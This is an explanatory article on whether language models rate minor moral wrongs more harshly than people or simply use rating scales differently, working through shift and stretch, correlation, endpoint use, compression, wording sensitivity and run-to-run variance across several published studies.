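# Extreme and low-variance moral ratings from language models: are models harsher on minor wrongs, or do they use the scale differently?

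## Moral ratings, and the ways two raters' numbers can differ

Large language models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT, can rate how wrong an act is on a numerical scale. Since 2023, psychologists and computer scientists have compared these ratings with people's, mostly to find out whether models could stand in for human participants in research. Model ratings tend to be nearer the ends of the scale than people's average ratings, and they change little when a researcher repeats the question. Comparisons of averages therefore tend to make models look harsher than people, on small wrongs as well as grave ones. But a rating depends on how the rater uses the scale as well as what the rater thinks of the act. Two raters who think the same of an act can easily give it different numbers, so a harsher rating doesn't show that models think small wrongs are worse than people do.

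### Vignettes, scales and averages

Most of the evidence comes from vignette studies. A vignette is a short description of an act, often a single sentence. Participants read it and rate how wrong, or how ethical, the act is on a numbered scale with labelled ends, called a wrongness scale.

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, ran a fairly typical rating study. They took 30 acts from older psychological studies and put them into the same form, with "Person X" as the doer. For example, Person X closes a lift door before an elderly neighbour can get in, copies a classmate's answers in an exam, or finds an expensive briefcase and tries to trace its owner. The team recruited 400 Americans online, dropped those who failed an attention check, and had the remaining 374 rate either these acts or a reworded set. The scale ran from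 −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical).

For each act, the researcher calculates the average rating and the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance between one person's rating and the average. The lift door got an average of −2.36 and a standard deviation of 1.78, which is a large between-person spread. Someone one standard deviation more lenient than the average would give a rating of about −0.6, hardly wrong at all. Someone one standard deviation harsher would give about −4.1, but the scale ends at −4, so participants could not go lower however strongly they felt about the neighbour.

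On a two-sided scale like this one, the midpoint is zero and stands for a morally neutral act. On a one-sided scale from 0 (not wrong at all) to 10 (as wrong as can be), the midpoint is 5 and stands for a moderately wrong act. Extremity, the distance of ratings from the midpoint in either direction, therefore has a different moral meaning on the two scales, which matters particularly for minor wrongs.

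### Why researchers put the same questions to models

*Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) asked whether a model could do part of the work of human participants. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 464 scenarios from five published papers, ranging from yelling at a server to saving someone from an oncoming car, after showing it 16 others as examples. They plotted the model's ratings against the human averages, both on a scale from −4 to +4, and found a correlation of .95. A correlation of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means no linear relation.

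The paper calls the result an anecdote and suggests that morality might be an easy case, because so much moral judgment depends on features that a text states openly, such as an intentional agent and a vulnerable victim. It also warns that any one model can act as only a single participant, since training tends to collapse many people's opinions into the most common one.

Because of that last caveat, a rater can look harsher than the average while giving the most common answer. Suppose ten people rate an act, and five of them write −4 while the others write −3, −2, −1, 0 and 0. The average is −2.6. An eleventh person who writes −4 looks 1.4 points harsher than the group, even though half the group gave the same answer. Comparing one model with a human average has the same problem, because a single rating can be at an endpoint of the scale, but an average can be there only if everyone chooses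 that endpoint.

Schröder and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer models, again showing them a few rated scenarios first. The ratings from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, had a .99 correlation with people's average ratings of the 30 original acts. Yet its mean rating of the lift door was −3.47, more than a point harsher than people's −2.36. These results are compatible if we distinguish how wrong a rater judges an act to be from the number the rater gives it.

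### Shift and stretch

A simple measurement model does the separating:

rating = a + b × severity judgment, cut off at the endpoints.

The severity judgment is how wrong the rater thinks the act is, before giving it a number. The shift, a, is a habit of placing every act higher or lower by the same amount. The stretch, b, is a habit of multiplying all distances between acts by the same factor. A rater with a = 0 and b = 1 reports the severity judgment unchanged.

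Suppose three raters use a one-sided scale from 0 to 10 to rate four acts: pushing into a queue, copying in an exam, spreading a false rumour and beating a dog. They agree completely on how bad these acts are.

| Rater | Queue | Exam | Rumour | Dog | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (a = 0, b = 1) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Second (a = 0, b = 1.5) | 3 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 7 |
| Third (a = 2, b = 1) | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 7 |

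The second rater would have rated the dog 12, but the scale ends at 10. By their means, the second and third raters are both two points harsher than the first, though neither thinks any of the four acts is worse than the first rater does. The two habits change individual ratings differently. Shift adds two points to every rating, so the queue's rating rises most in proportion. Stretch adds one point to the queue and three to the rumour.

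The top of the scale also limits the gap between ratings. The first rater puts two points between the rumour and the dog, but the second has room for only one. With a higher b, both acts would be rated 10. Compression among wrongs means giving nearly the same rating to wrongs that people rate far apart. A rater who sees the difference between two wrongs can still compress their ratings by running out of scale.

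The second rater in the example multiplies distances from zero, whereas stretching usually means multiplying distances from the midpoint. The two are the same on a two-sided scale, where the midpoint is zero, and stretching gives bad acts worse ratings and good acts better ones. They differ on the 0 to 10 scale. A rater who stretched the first rater's numbers by 1.5 around the midpoint of 5 would write 0.5, 3.5, 6.5 and 9.5, which in the formula is a = −2.5 and b = 1.5. That rater looks milder than the first on the queue and harsher on the dog. A tendency to use the ends of the scale therefore makes minor wrongs look worse on a two-sided scale but can make them look better on a one-sided one, so anyone comparing results across studies has to check which kind of scale each study used.

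Now add a fourth rater, who has no unusual habits at all but sincerely thinks each act two points worse than the others do. This rater writes 4, 6, 8 and 10, exactly what the third rater wrote. No amount of staring at the two rows of numbers will tell them apart, and more acts would not help. If harsher judgments add c to every severity judgment s, then a rater with shift a − bc who holds them produces

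(a − bc) + b(s + c) = a + bs,

which is what a rater with shift a and the milder judgments produces. The same trick works for stretch, because doubling every severity judgment and halving b leaves every rating where it was. Telling a harsher severity judgment from a habit of scale use takes some information beyond the ratings under test, such as acts on which one may assume the raters agree, or questions that need no scale.

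Ratings still carry some information on their own. Shift and stretch apply to all acts alike, so they cannot explain why two raters disagree about one act but not about others that people rate the same. Dillion and colleagues reported two possible examples in 2023. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team and GPT-3.5 did not, while GPT-3.5 was harsher than people on killing enemies in war. A general tendency to give low ratings would not explain why GPT-3.5 was harsher about the killing but not about the coaches. These look like differences in judgment, or at least in how the model processed those descriptions.

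### What a correlation leaves out

To compute a correlation one takes each rater's distances from that rater's own mean, divides them by that rater's own standard deviation, multiplies the two raters' results act by act and averages the products. A shift moves the ratings and their mean together, so the distances stay as they were. A stretch multiplies the distances and the standard deviation by the same b, which cancels. For any a and any positive b, then, and as long as no rating hits an endpoint,

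r(a + bx, y) = r(x, y).

In the table, the first rater's scores correlate at exactly 1 with the third rater's and with those of the fourth, who is sincerely harsh. The first and second raters correlate at .98, short of 1 only because a 12 had to be recorded as a 10. Shift, stretch and real harshness are all compatible with a high correlation, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

The average squared gap between two raters shows what is missing. It splits into three parts:

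mean squared gap = (difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)² + 2(1 − r) × (product of the standard deviations).

Only the last part contains r. The mean squared gap between the first and third raters is 4, and all of it comes from the difference in their means.

Choosing a model by correlation can mean missing the one whose ratings are closest to people's. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected ratings of 144 scenarios from 727 Americans and compared them with four models' ratings. GPT-5 had the highest correlation with the human averages, .97, but its mean squared error was 1.00. Qwen-3-32B, a much smaller open model from Alibaba, had the smallest error, 0.57.

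The same study found that the average signed gap between GPT-5's ratings and people's was about zero on the 72 older scenarios. This is evidence against an overall shift, but very weak evidence about stretch, because the average combines good and bad acts. A stretched rater rates bad acts too low and good acts too high, and the two errors cancel. Testing whether the model is harsher on minor wrongs therefore requires looking at the wrongs separately.

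Mixing good and bad acts also inflates the correlation. Suppose people's averages for eight acts are −3.5, −3, −2.5, −2, 2, 2.5, 3 and 3.5, and a model answers −4 to every bad act and +4 to every good one. The correlation is .98, even though the model draws no distinction among the wrongs. Real sets of vignettes can come close to this. In the 30 original acts that Schröder and colleagues used, people put 14 on the unethical side and 16 on the ethical side, and no act had an average between −1.96 and +2.40. With a gap that wide, a rater can get close to a correlation of .99 just by telling good acts from bad ones. Whether the rater also agrees with people about how bad the lift door is, compared with a false rumour or a beaten animal, has little effect on the correlation. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a comparison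 that found high correlations along with clear gaps on 52 of 60 acts.

### People use scales differently too

People's ratings also depend on how they use the scale. Survey researchers have long studied response styles, which are tendencies to answer in a certain way regardless of the question's content. Extreme response style is the tendency to choose the endpoints, and it corresponds roughly to a stretch above 1. *Subjective data, objective data and the role of bias in predictive modelling* lists it among nine common styles and describes such styles as fairly stable in a person over time. The list also includes general tendencies to answer positively or negatively, which behave much like shift.

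Researchers measure extreme response style by counting endpoint answers to items that have little content in common. In *Generalized tendency to make extreme trait judgements from faces*, participants rated their agreement with 16 unrelated statements, on topics such as being a homebody or eating too much, on a scale from 1 to 6. The measure was the share of answers that were a 1 or a 6. This method depends on the statements being unrelated and open to opinion. *Assessing Emotional Intelligence Abilities, Acquiescent and Extreme Responding in Situational Judgment Tests* points out that when an item has a clearly right or wrong answer, a competent respondent will choose the endpoint because it is correct. Moral vignettes have the same problem. One act in the Schröder set is executing a squad of surrendering soldiers, and a rater who gives it −4 may judge it to be that wrong. Counting a model's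 endpoint answers is therefore a poor way to show that it has an extreme response style.

In *How Extreme Is It Anyways?*, Schoenmakers, Tijmstra and colleagues (2026) looked for extreme response style in 1,457 datasets from PISA, the international survey of 15-year-old students. Each dataset covered one attitude scale in one country in one year. They compared seven statistical models on every dataset, six that included extreme response style and one that didn't, and the model without it was never the best of the seven. These were teenagers answering four-option questions about things like maths anxiety, so the result doesn't carry over directly to adults rating wrongs, but it makes it look unlikely that everyone in a population uses a scale the same way.

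Schoenmakers and colleagues point out that extreme response style has no natural neutral point. Researchers can detect that some respondents favour the ends of the scale more than others do, but there is no correct amount to compare them with. A claim that a model overuses the endpoints can therefore only mean that it uses them more than the people in that study did. They also warn that the style distorts comparisons between groups by biasing the estimates of each group's mean and variance. Comparisons between a model and a human sample are open to the same distortion.

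Even the wording of the question can move people's ratings towards the ends of the scale. In *The Importance of Moral Construal*, Van Bavel, Packer and colleagues (2012) had 44 students rate 104 actions, from recycling to shoplifting, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each student rated a random half of the actions morally (how wrong or right would it be for you to do this?) and the other half pragmatically (how bad or good for you personally?). The researchers measured extremity by squaring each rating's distance from the overall mean of 4.05. This measure averaged 5.85 for moral ratings and 5.59 for pragmatic ones, a marginal difference (p = .067). The square roots of these averages give typical distances of about 2.42 and 2.36 scale points, so the difference was also small. The mean ratings were nearly the same, at 4.07 for moral and 4.04 for pragmatic.

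The two questions in that experiment also had different labels, "very wrong" to "very right" and "very bad" to "very good", and Van Bavel and colleagues conceded that the labels alone might have produced the effect. They repeated the experiment with identical labels and got 5.53 against 5.32 (p = .05). In a third experiment, the same students rated the same actions both ways, and the difference grew to 5.10 against 4.64 (p < .01). The effect therefore seems real but modest. Van Bavel and colleagues interpret it as a change in how people evaluate the action, but the data would look the same if people used the numbers differently when asked for a moral rating.

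### The lift door again

People gave the lift door −2.36 on average, and GPT-4o-mini gave it −3.47. For someone who always pays off debts before buying things, people averaged 2.56 and the model gave 3.70. A pure shift doesn't fit both acts, because it would have lowered the model's rating of the good act as well. A stretch fits much better, since multiplying people's averages by 1.47 gives −3.47 and 3.76, close to the model's ratings. From these two acts alone, one would conclude that the model makes the same moral judgments as people but uses more extreme numbers to express them.

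But the same factor fails on another of the milder wrongs in the set, a man whipping his pony because it broke out of its pen. People's mean rating was −1.96. Stretching that by the factor gives −2.88, but the model's mean was −3.58, so a single stretch can't explain the whole difference. The model may treat whipping a pony as worse than people do, or it may rate nearly every wrong close to −4, with little regard to how serious it is. Or people's average may be milder because they disagree about the act, while the model returns one common answer. Any of these could also explain why a model rates other minor wrongs more harshly than people do.

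## How far model ratings sit toward the ends of the scale

The pony and the lift door are two of the 30 acts that Schröder and colleagues used, and the whole set shows the gap more fully. Four common measures of the gap are the signed difference for each act, the mean distance from the midpoint, the share of answers at an endpoint, and the number of distinct values a rater uses. The same ratings can show a large gap or almost none, depending on the measure.

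### The gap on 30 acts

Each participant was randomly assigned to rate either the original or the reworded acts, so roughly 187 people rated each original act. The models got the same instructions as the people, including a warning that some behaviours might seem bizarre but were not errors. Each query then gave a few example acts with ratings, followed by the acts to rate. The team sent each query ten times and averaged the answers. Here are nine of the acts in their original wording, with GPT-4o-mini's ratings.

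| Act | People | GPT-4o-mini | Signed difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whipped a pony for breaking out of its pen | −1.96 | −3.58 | −1.62 |
| Copied a classmate's answers in an exam | −2.24 | −3.80 | −1.56 |
| Closed the lift door on an elderly neighbour | −2.36 | −3.47 | −1.11 |
| Took a shortcut to win a marathon | −2.51 | −3.80 | −1.29 |
| Started a false rumour about a colleague's past | −3.14 | −3.85 | −0.71 |
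| Shook a baby until it suffered brain damage | −3.49 | −4.00 | −0.51 |
| Turned down a well-paid job at a weapons maker | 2.40 | 3.86 | +1.46 |
| Told a shop owner she had given too much change | 2.85 | 3.85 | +1.00 |
| Found a briefcase and tried to trace its owner | 3.36 | 3.64 | +0.28 |

The signed difference is the model's mean rating minus people's mean rating, so a negative number means the model was harsher. It averages −1.11 across the 14 wrongs and +0.69 across the 16 good acts. Across the whole set it averages only −0.15, because the negative and positive differences mostly cancel.

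Even for a single act, the signed difference depends on how far people's rating is from −4, the end of the scale. People rated the shaken baby at −3.49, so the model could be at most 0.51 points harsher, which it was. On the pony, it could be up to 2.04 points harsher and was 1.62 points harsher. A model that answered −4 to every wrong would therefore differ most from people on the wrongs they consider mildest, even though it treated all wrongs the same.

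Dividing each gap by the room available corrects for this. The model's rating then covers 79% of the distance to the end of the scale for the pony, 87% for the marathon, 89% for the exam and 100% for the baby. The lift door, which looks like the clearest case of harshness about minor wrongs, comes out at 68%, the lowest of all 14 wrongs. This correction isn't neutral either, since it counts a step near the end of the scale for more than a step near the middle. But such a simple division changes the ranking of acts by "harshness" so much that the raw ranking is weak evidence.

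### Distance from the midpoint

The mean distance from the midpoint ignores direction, so good and bad acts don't cancel out. Over the 30 acts, it is 2.88 for people's average ratings and 3.77 for the model's, out of a maximum of 4. The model's average is further from the midpoint than people's on 29 of the acts. The exception is giving someone a coat when it was cold, which people rated 3.09 on average and the model 3.04. A single outlying answer may explain this exception, since nine answers near 3.8 and one of −4 would produce both the model's average and its unusually large standard deviation.

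These figures still compare one model's answers with an average over many people, which can be closer to the midpoint than most of their own answers. The published standard deviations help here, because for any act

mean of squared ratings = (mean rating)² + (standard deviation)².

Over the 30 acts, the mean of the squared human ratings is about 11.04, and its square root is 3.32. The mean distance of individual answers from the midpoint cannot be larger than this, or smaller than the 2.88 calculated from the averaged ratings. The model's mean distance was larger, at 3.77, so averaging could account for at most half of the gap in extremity. The model's ratings are therefore more extreme than the typical participant's over the whole set, though no single act is enough to show this.

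### Answers at the endpoints

The share of answers at an endpoint is the closest measure of the complaint that models overuse the ends of the scale. Calculating it generally requires individual answers, and it can be worked out from published means in only a few cases. A mean is exactly −4 or +4 only if all ten runs gave that endpoint. That happened for three wrongs (shaking the baby, executing surrendering soldiers and eating pizza off a dead body in a morgue) and one good act, shielding a partner from falling debris.

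People also choose endpoints often, but their averages don't show it. The shaken baby has a human mean of −3.49 and a standard deviation of 1.61. If participants answered in whole numbers, at least 78% of them must have chosen −4 to produce those figures. At least a few must also have rated the act as ethical, presumably because they misread the scale. The half-point gap on this act therefore comes from a minority of participants, and most gave the same answer as the model. For the lift door, the mean and standard deviation are compatible with anything from nobody to about half the participants choosing −4, so only the individual ratings can show whether the model's answer was unusual.

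The answer format affects the endpoint share too. The model almost certainly answered in decimals, because many of its means have two decimal places, such as −3.47 and −3.98, and an average of ten whole numbers has at most one. An answer of −3.9 doesn't count as an endpoint, though a model restricted to whole numbers would probably have given −4. Rounding the means to whole numbers avoids this problem, and 26 of the model's 30 means then become −4 or +4, while none of people's averages do.

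The decimals probably came from the example ratings in the prompt. Schröder and colleagues followed the procedure of the 2023 study by Dillion and colleagues. According to Vaiano's Brazilian magazine article *A ética segundo ChatGPT*, the 2023 study gave the model 16 example scenarios with people's average ratings. If the later prompt also contained averages, the model had decimals to imitate. Averages over many people rarely reach the endpoints, so such examples should also pull a model's ratings inwards, and the gap might be larger without them. But a few examples of very good and very bad acts could pull the ratings outwards. Running the same prompt with and without examples would separate their effect from the way the model uses the scale by default.

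### Counting distinct values

In a *Scientific Reports* paper, Matthew Grizzard and colleagues compared average moral ratings of 60 acts from 940 people with ratings from two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 from 2022 and GPT-4o from 2024. One model used nine different values across the 60 acts and the other used 16, while the human averages took 57. Ohio State University described this as clumping and said the models gave identical scores to situations that people saw as very different.

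Most of the difference between 9 and 57 would appear even if the models judged exactly as people do. If 100 people rate an act in whole numbers from −4 to +4, their average can take any of 801 values, so two acts will rarely tie. A single rater on the same scale can give only nine values, however finely that rater distinguishes between acts.

The number of distinct values depends heavily on the precision of the ratings, as the 30 acts from the other study show. To two decimal places, people's averages take 30 distinct values and GPT-4o-mini's take 23. Rounded to whole numbers, people's averages take only four values (−3, −2, 2 and 3), and so do the model's (−4, −3, 3 and 4). These equal counts are also misleading, because 13 of the model's 14 ratings of wrongs round to −4.

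Counting ties between pairs of acts works better. The 14 wrongs form 91 pairs. After rounding, people's average ratings tie on 46 of them and the model's ratings tie on 78. This is evidence that the model's ratings of wrongs are compressed, and the difference doesn't come from comparing averages with single answers, since both sets of ratings are rounded the same way.

The direction of the gaps in Grizzard's study is more informative than the count of values. The models tended to rate bad acts as worse than people did and good acts as better, as we would expect if their ratings were stretched away from the midpoint. But they also rated neutral acts as better. Stretching doesn't move an act that is already at the midpoint, so the higher ratings for neutral acts must have another cause, such as a small upward shift or a tendency to find something commendable in ordinary behaviour. Either would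 be evidence against the idea that models are harsh across the board.

A count of acts with clear gaps, such as the 52 mentioned earlier, partly reflects the size of the human sample. With 187 raters and a standard deviation of 1.8, chance variation in who took part moves an average by only about 0.13 points, so even modest gaps stand out. If a clear gap is one at least twice as large as this chance variation, calculated separately for each act, GPT-4o-mini has one on 27 of the 30 acts. With more participants, more acts would show clear gaps even if the model's ratings were no further from people's.

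### When a small change of wording removes the wrong

The original 30 acts include no very slight wrongs. Even the one about the pony is about halfway to the unethical end of the scale. Schröder and colleagues reworded acts so that their meaning changed a great deal, sometimes by changing only one letter, and predicted that people's ratings would move more than the models'. The reworded acts come closer to the middle of the scale.

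| Reworded act | Original detail | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed the lift door before an elderly mosquito could get in | neighbour | 1.22 | −3.28 |
| Cut off a local elder's beard to shave him | to shame him | 0.48 | −3.82 |
| Lashed a pony with a blade of grass | a whip | −1.10 | −3.56 |
| Set traps to kill rats | stray cats | 1.24 | −1.59 |
| Copied a classmate's notes about the final exam | answer sheet | −1.27 | −2.37 |

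People's ratings changed by 2.20 points on average between the original acts and the reworded ones, and GPT-4o-mini's changed by 0.42. The correlation between the model's ratings and people's fell from .99 on the original acts to .53 on the reworded ones. People's average ratings moved closer to the midpoint, from a mean distance of 2.88 to about 1.1, while the model's mean distance stayed near 3.5.

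Other models changed their ratings somewhat more, GPT-3.5 by 0.75 points on average and Llama-3.1 70b, an open model from Meta, by 1.18. Centaur, a version of that Llama model trained on about ten million human responses from 160 psychology experiments, changed its ratings by 1.25, so training on human answers made little difference here. Schröder and colleagues conclude that models respond more to similar wording than to similar meaning.

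The signed difference for the mosquito item is −4.50, far larger than for any of the original acts. This is probably because the model rated something close to the familiar sentence about an elderly neighbour, not because it is strict about mosquitoes. The same problem could affect ratings of ordinary minor wrongs, though less strongly, if their descriptions resemble those of worse acts. A researcher who finds a model harsh on a minor wrong should therefore alter the morally relevant detail and check that the rating changes.

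The model's ratings did reflect some of the changes. It rated the rat traps more than two points less harshly than the cat traps, and copying notes 1.43 points less harshly than copying an answer sheet. Copying notes is perhaps the most natural example of a slight wrong in either set, and the model rated it 1.1 points more harshly than people did, though well short of the end of the scale. People's ratings of the reworded acts mostly had standard deviations of around 2 or higher, so an average near zero often means that people disagreed or were puzzled by the sentence, not that they agreed the act was neutral.

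### Slight wrongs rated at zero

A larger comparison found that models judged several kinds of wrong less harshly than people did. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) gave 21 models from six companies 116 vignettes that Scott Clifford and colleagues published in 2015. The vignettes are based on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral intuitions into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Each vignette describes either a breach of mainly one foundation, such as a girl taking the car after her curfew against her father's orders (authority), or a breach of social convention only, such as someone using an old rotary phone and refusing to buy a new one.

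The models rated each act from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong), with a label on every point. Kirgis asked about each act separately and, for most models, averaged ten answers. The measure was the signed difference, averaged over all the vignettes in a foundation:

Δ = mean of (model's rating − people's average rating).

On average, the models were harsher than people on care, fairness and liberty, and milder on loyalty, authority and sanctity. They differed most from people on loyalty. All the models except those from Meta and xAI gave breaches of convention an average rating of about zero, below the human average.

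A general shift towards harshness can't produce this pattern, because it would have raised the loyalty ratings as well. Polarisation might, because stretching ratings away from the midpoint of 2 on this one-sided scale makes slight wrongs look milder and serious ones worse. If the loyalty and convention vignettes mostly describe slight wrongs and the care vignettes mostly serious ones, stretching alone could account for much of what Kirgis found. The averages by foundation can't show whether it does, because each combines mild and grave breaches. A better test would plot the signed difference between model and human ratings for each act against people's average rating. Under polarisation, the points from all the foundations should lie along one rising line that crosses zero near the midpoint. If the models give less weight to loyalty itself, the loyalty points should lie below the others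 at the same level of severity.

A model that always gave the most common human answer could also look more extreme than people, without stretching the scale. Suppose 80% of people give the rotary phone a 0, 15% give it a 1 and 5% give it a 2. The average is 0.25, so a model that answers 0 looks more lenient than people, although it agrees with 80% of them. At the other end of the scale, a model that gives the most common answer looks harsher than people, as with the shaken baby. Comparing the model with the most common human answer as well as the average would show how much of the gap comes from this.

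Kirgis favours an explanation based on content and reads the pattern as a liberal slant, since earlier research found that American conservatives give more weight to loyalty, authority and sanctity than liberals do. Kirgis suggests that one reason may be that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train models to show. For example, an employee who jokes with competitors about his company's bad year is disloyal but may well be telling the truth. Kirgis presents this as a hypothesis to test, and the paper has no evidence about which stage of training produced the differences.

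There are also reasons for caution about the numbers. The human ratings are about ten years older than the models' ratings and come from a single sample. For xAI's models and most of OpenAI's, Kirgis did not use repeated runs but took the model's three likeliest answers, multiplied each rating by its probability and added the results. As printed, the formula does not divide by the total probability of the three, so any remaining probability counts as a rating of zero. A model that put 50% on 2, 25% on 1 and 15% on 3 would score 1.70 instead of 1.89. The error is negligible when a model is nearly certain of its answer, but it always makes ratings look milder, so it may have contributed to the particularly low loyalty ratings of OpenAI's models.

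A study without ratings gives some evidence for the explanation from content. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 and four other models choose the worse of two breaches from the same collection of vignettes. They grouped the vignettes by people's severity ratings, so a model that merely exaggerated severity would have had little reason to favour one foundation over another. The model's answers fitted a single ranking in 36 of 60 sets of choices, and breaches of authority and loyalty ranked as the two least wrong in 20 of those 36. But most people in an earlier study also put loyalty last, so the choices do not show that models value it less than people do. Reversing the order of the two breaches also changed the ranking, or whether there was one, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

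### Ratings from newer models

There is little rating data from models released in 2026. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) collected moral ratings from GPT-5.4 and many other models on a scale from −10 to +10. They were testing whether models confuse moral goodness with good grammar or a high price. They compared the models' moral ratings with people's by correlation, which can't show whether the models' ratings were more extreme, because stretching all the ratings by the same factor leaves it unchanged. They addressed a common weakness of rating studies by showing the models ten randomly chosen sentences at a time. A model that sees only one act has nothing to compare it with, but a rater who sees several together can keep the end of the scale for the worst.

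In their human data, people's average ratings also came close to the ends of the scale when the acts were extreme enough. Donating a kidney to save a stranger averaged 9.05 out of 10, and selling counterfeit cancer medication to desperate patients averaged −8.14. How extreme people's ratings look next to a model's therefore depends partly on which acts the researcher picks.

Other recent work uses older models or asks about something other than wrongness. *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (2026) measures wrongness, but its two models, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, date from 2025. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) compared five models with people on the character and motives of someone who decides whether to disclose something. In one of its two comparisons, the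 models' character ratings correlated with people's at .90 to .95. On a scale from 1 to 6, however, the models rated helpful motives 1.13 points higher and competitive motives 1.07 points lower than people did. These gaps are about the same size as the one on the lift door, but here the models' ratings were kinder than people's.

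## How much ratings vary between runs, and why that is not variation between people

Schröder and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the lift door had a standard deviation of 0.19 over ten runs, against 1.78 for the people who rated the same act. The first figure is a run-to-run spread, which measures how much one model varies when a researcher repeats a prompt, while the second is a between-person spread, which measures how much people disagree. A researcher who treats runs as participants will find gaps between models and people that look much larger, and much more certain, than the evidence supports.

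### The "correct answer" effect

In *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) ran 14 psychology studies on text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. The studies came from Many Labs 2, a large project that had repeated well-known experiments. The researchers collected about 1,000 runs per study but could not analyse six of the 14 as planned, because the model gave the same answer nearly every time to a question the analysis depended on. They called this the "correct answer" effect, since the model answered questions about politics, preference and morality as if each had one correct answer. They set the threshold for the effect at 99% of runs giving the same answer, which they admit is arbitrary.

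Two of the six studies collected moral judgments. In one, a bystander pushes a large man in front of a trolley to save five people. The answer was "impermissible" in all 1,030 runs and from 83% of the people in Many Labs 2. In the other, the chairman of a company approves a programme that has a harmful side effect. The model gave him the maximum blame, 7 on a scale from 1 to 7, in all 520 runs. Among 4,000 people, 49% gave a 7, 24% a 6 and 15% a 5, and the average was about 6.0. This makes the model look about one point harsher than people, even though almost half of them gave the same answer.

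Some of the uniform answers changed when Park and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options. When the chairman's decision had a helpful side effect, 99.2% of runs gave him the maximum praise in the original order, but 96.3% gave him no praise at all in the reversed order. The model's description of its own politics went from 99.6% strongly conservative to 99.3% strongly liberal, because nearly all runs chose the last option on the list in both orders. Six of the nine uniform answers stayed the same, including the ones on the trolley and on blame. Repeating the prompt a thousand times did not reveal that the other three depended on the order of the options.

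### Spread in later models

Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, checked whether the effect occurred only in OpenAI's older models. They gave eight studies to GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2.1, Google's Gemini Pro and Meta's Llama 2 Chat 70b, usually asking each model for 100 responses per study. The table gives standard deviations from four of the studies, averaged over the models. The answer scales differ between studies, so figures can be compared across a row but not down a column.

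| Judgment | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Blame for a harmful side effect | 1.32 | 0.30 |
| Praise for a helpful side effect | 1.41 | 0.77 |
| Relevance of moral considerations (questionnaire) | 1.23 | 1.01 |
| Whether someone broke a rule | 1.58 | 1.36 |
| Causation: both acts needed, nobody breaks a rule | 2.11 | 1.20 |
| Causation: both acts needed, one person breaks a rule | 1.78 | 1.47 |
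| Causation: either act enough, nobody breaks a rule | 1.93 | 1.35 |
| Causation: either act enough, one person breaks a rule | 2.05 | 1.70 |

In the causation study, people and models rated how far they agreed that someone had caused an outcome, such as setting off a motion detector. People's ratings had a larger standard deviation than any single model's in all four conditions. The study used four stories, and if each standard deviation in the table combines all four, some of the models' spread comes from differences between the stories, and their spread between runs was even smaller.

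The amount of variation also differed between models. Gemini Pro varied more than people did on the moral questionnaire (1.59) and on praise (1.65), while Claude 2.1 gave the same answer to the praise question every time. The models together varied nearly as much as people on whether someone had broken a rule. So a small spread between runs is common but not universal, and it depends on the question.

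A study of consent reports a stronger exception, but its figures are doubtful. It gives standard deviations of 13.11 for GPT-4's responses and 10.85 for people's. Participants rated consent from 1 to 7, and a standard deviation on that scale can't be much above 3. The original human study reported values between 0.84 and 1.41. The published figures must therefore be in some other unit or contain an error. GPT-4 may still have varied more than people, but this study is weak evidence of that.

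The researchers' choice of temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, also affected these spreads. Almeida and colleagues found that GPT-4's answers barely varied at its default temperature of 1, so they raised it to 1.2. They ran the other models, whose temperature settings have a different range, at 0.85 or 0.95. They chose all these values after a few trial runs.

In *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research*, Abdurahman, Atari and colleagues (2024) found a sharper contrast. They gave GPT-3.5 a questionnaire about moral values 1,000 times, with settings meant to maximise variation. The variance of people's answers was 43 to 121 times that of the model's, depending on the moral domain. In standard deviations (the square root of variance), the ratio is about 7 to 11, similar to the ratio of 9 for the lift door. The human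 sample covered 19 populations, and people from a single country might well have disagreed less.

More recent work has found the same tendency. In *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models*, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave killing a mean rating of 99.5 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 0.45. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes similar results from the Moral Machine, an experiment on whom a self-driving car should spare. Larger models agree closely with people's overall preferences, but their choices are almost deterministic, while people's are graded.

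### What repeated runs measure

A language model answers by giving every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score. Software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σₖ exp(zₖ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over all tokens, and T is the temperature. The probability of the most likely token approaches one as T approaches zero, and the probabilities become more equal as T grows.

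Suppose that each rating is a single token and that, at a temperature of 1, a model gives an act −4 with a probability of 70%, −3 with 25% and −2 with 5%. Changing only the temperature produces these results:

| Temperature | −4 | −3 | −2 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | −4.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 11% | 0.5% | −3.88 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 70% | 25% | 5% | −3.65 | 0.57 |
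| 2 | 54% | 32% | 14% | −3.39 | 0.72 |

The scores are the same in every row, but the standard deviation ranges from 0 to 0.72. The mean changes too, because a low temperature favours the most likely answer, which in this example is an endpoint. A researcher who sets the temperature near zero to get reproducible results may therefore make the model look harsher. No row is the right one to compare with people, because a human sample has no equivalent of temperature.

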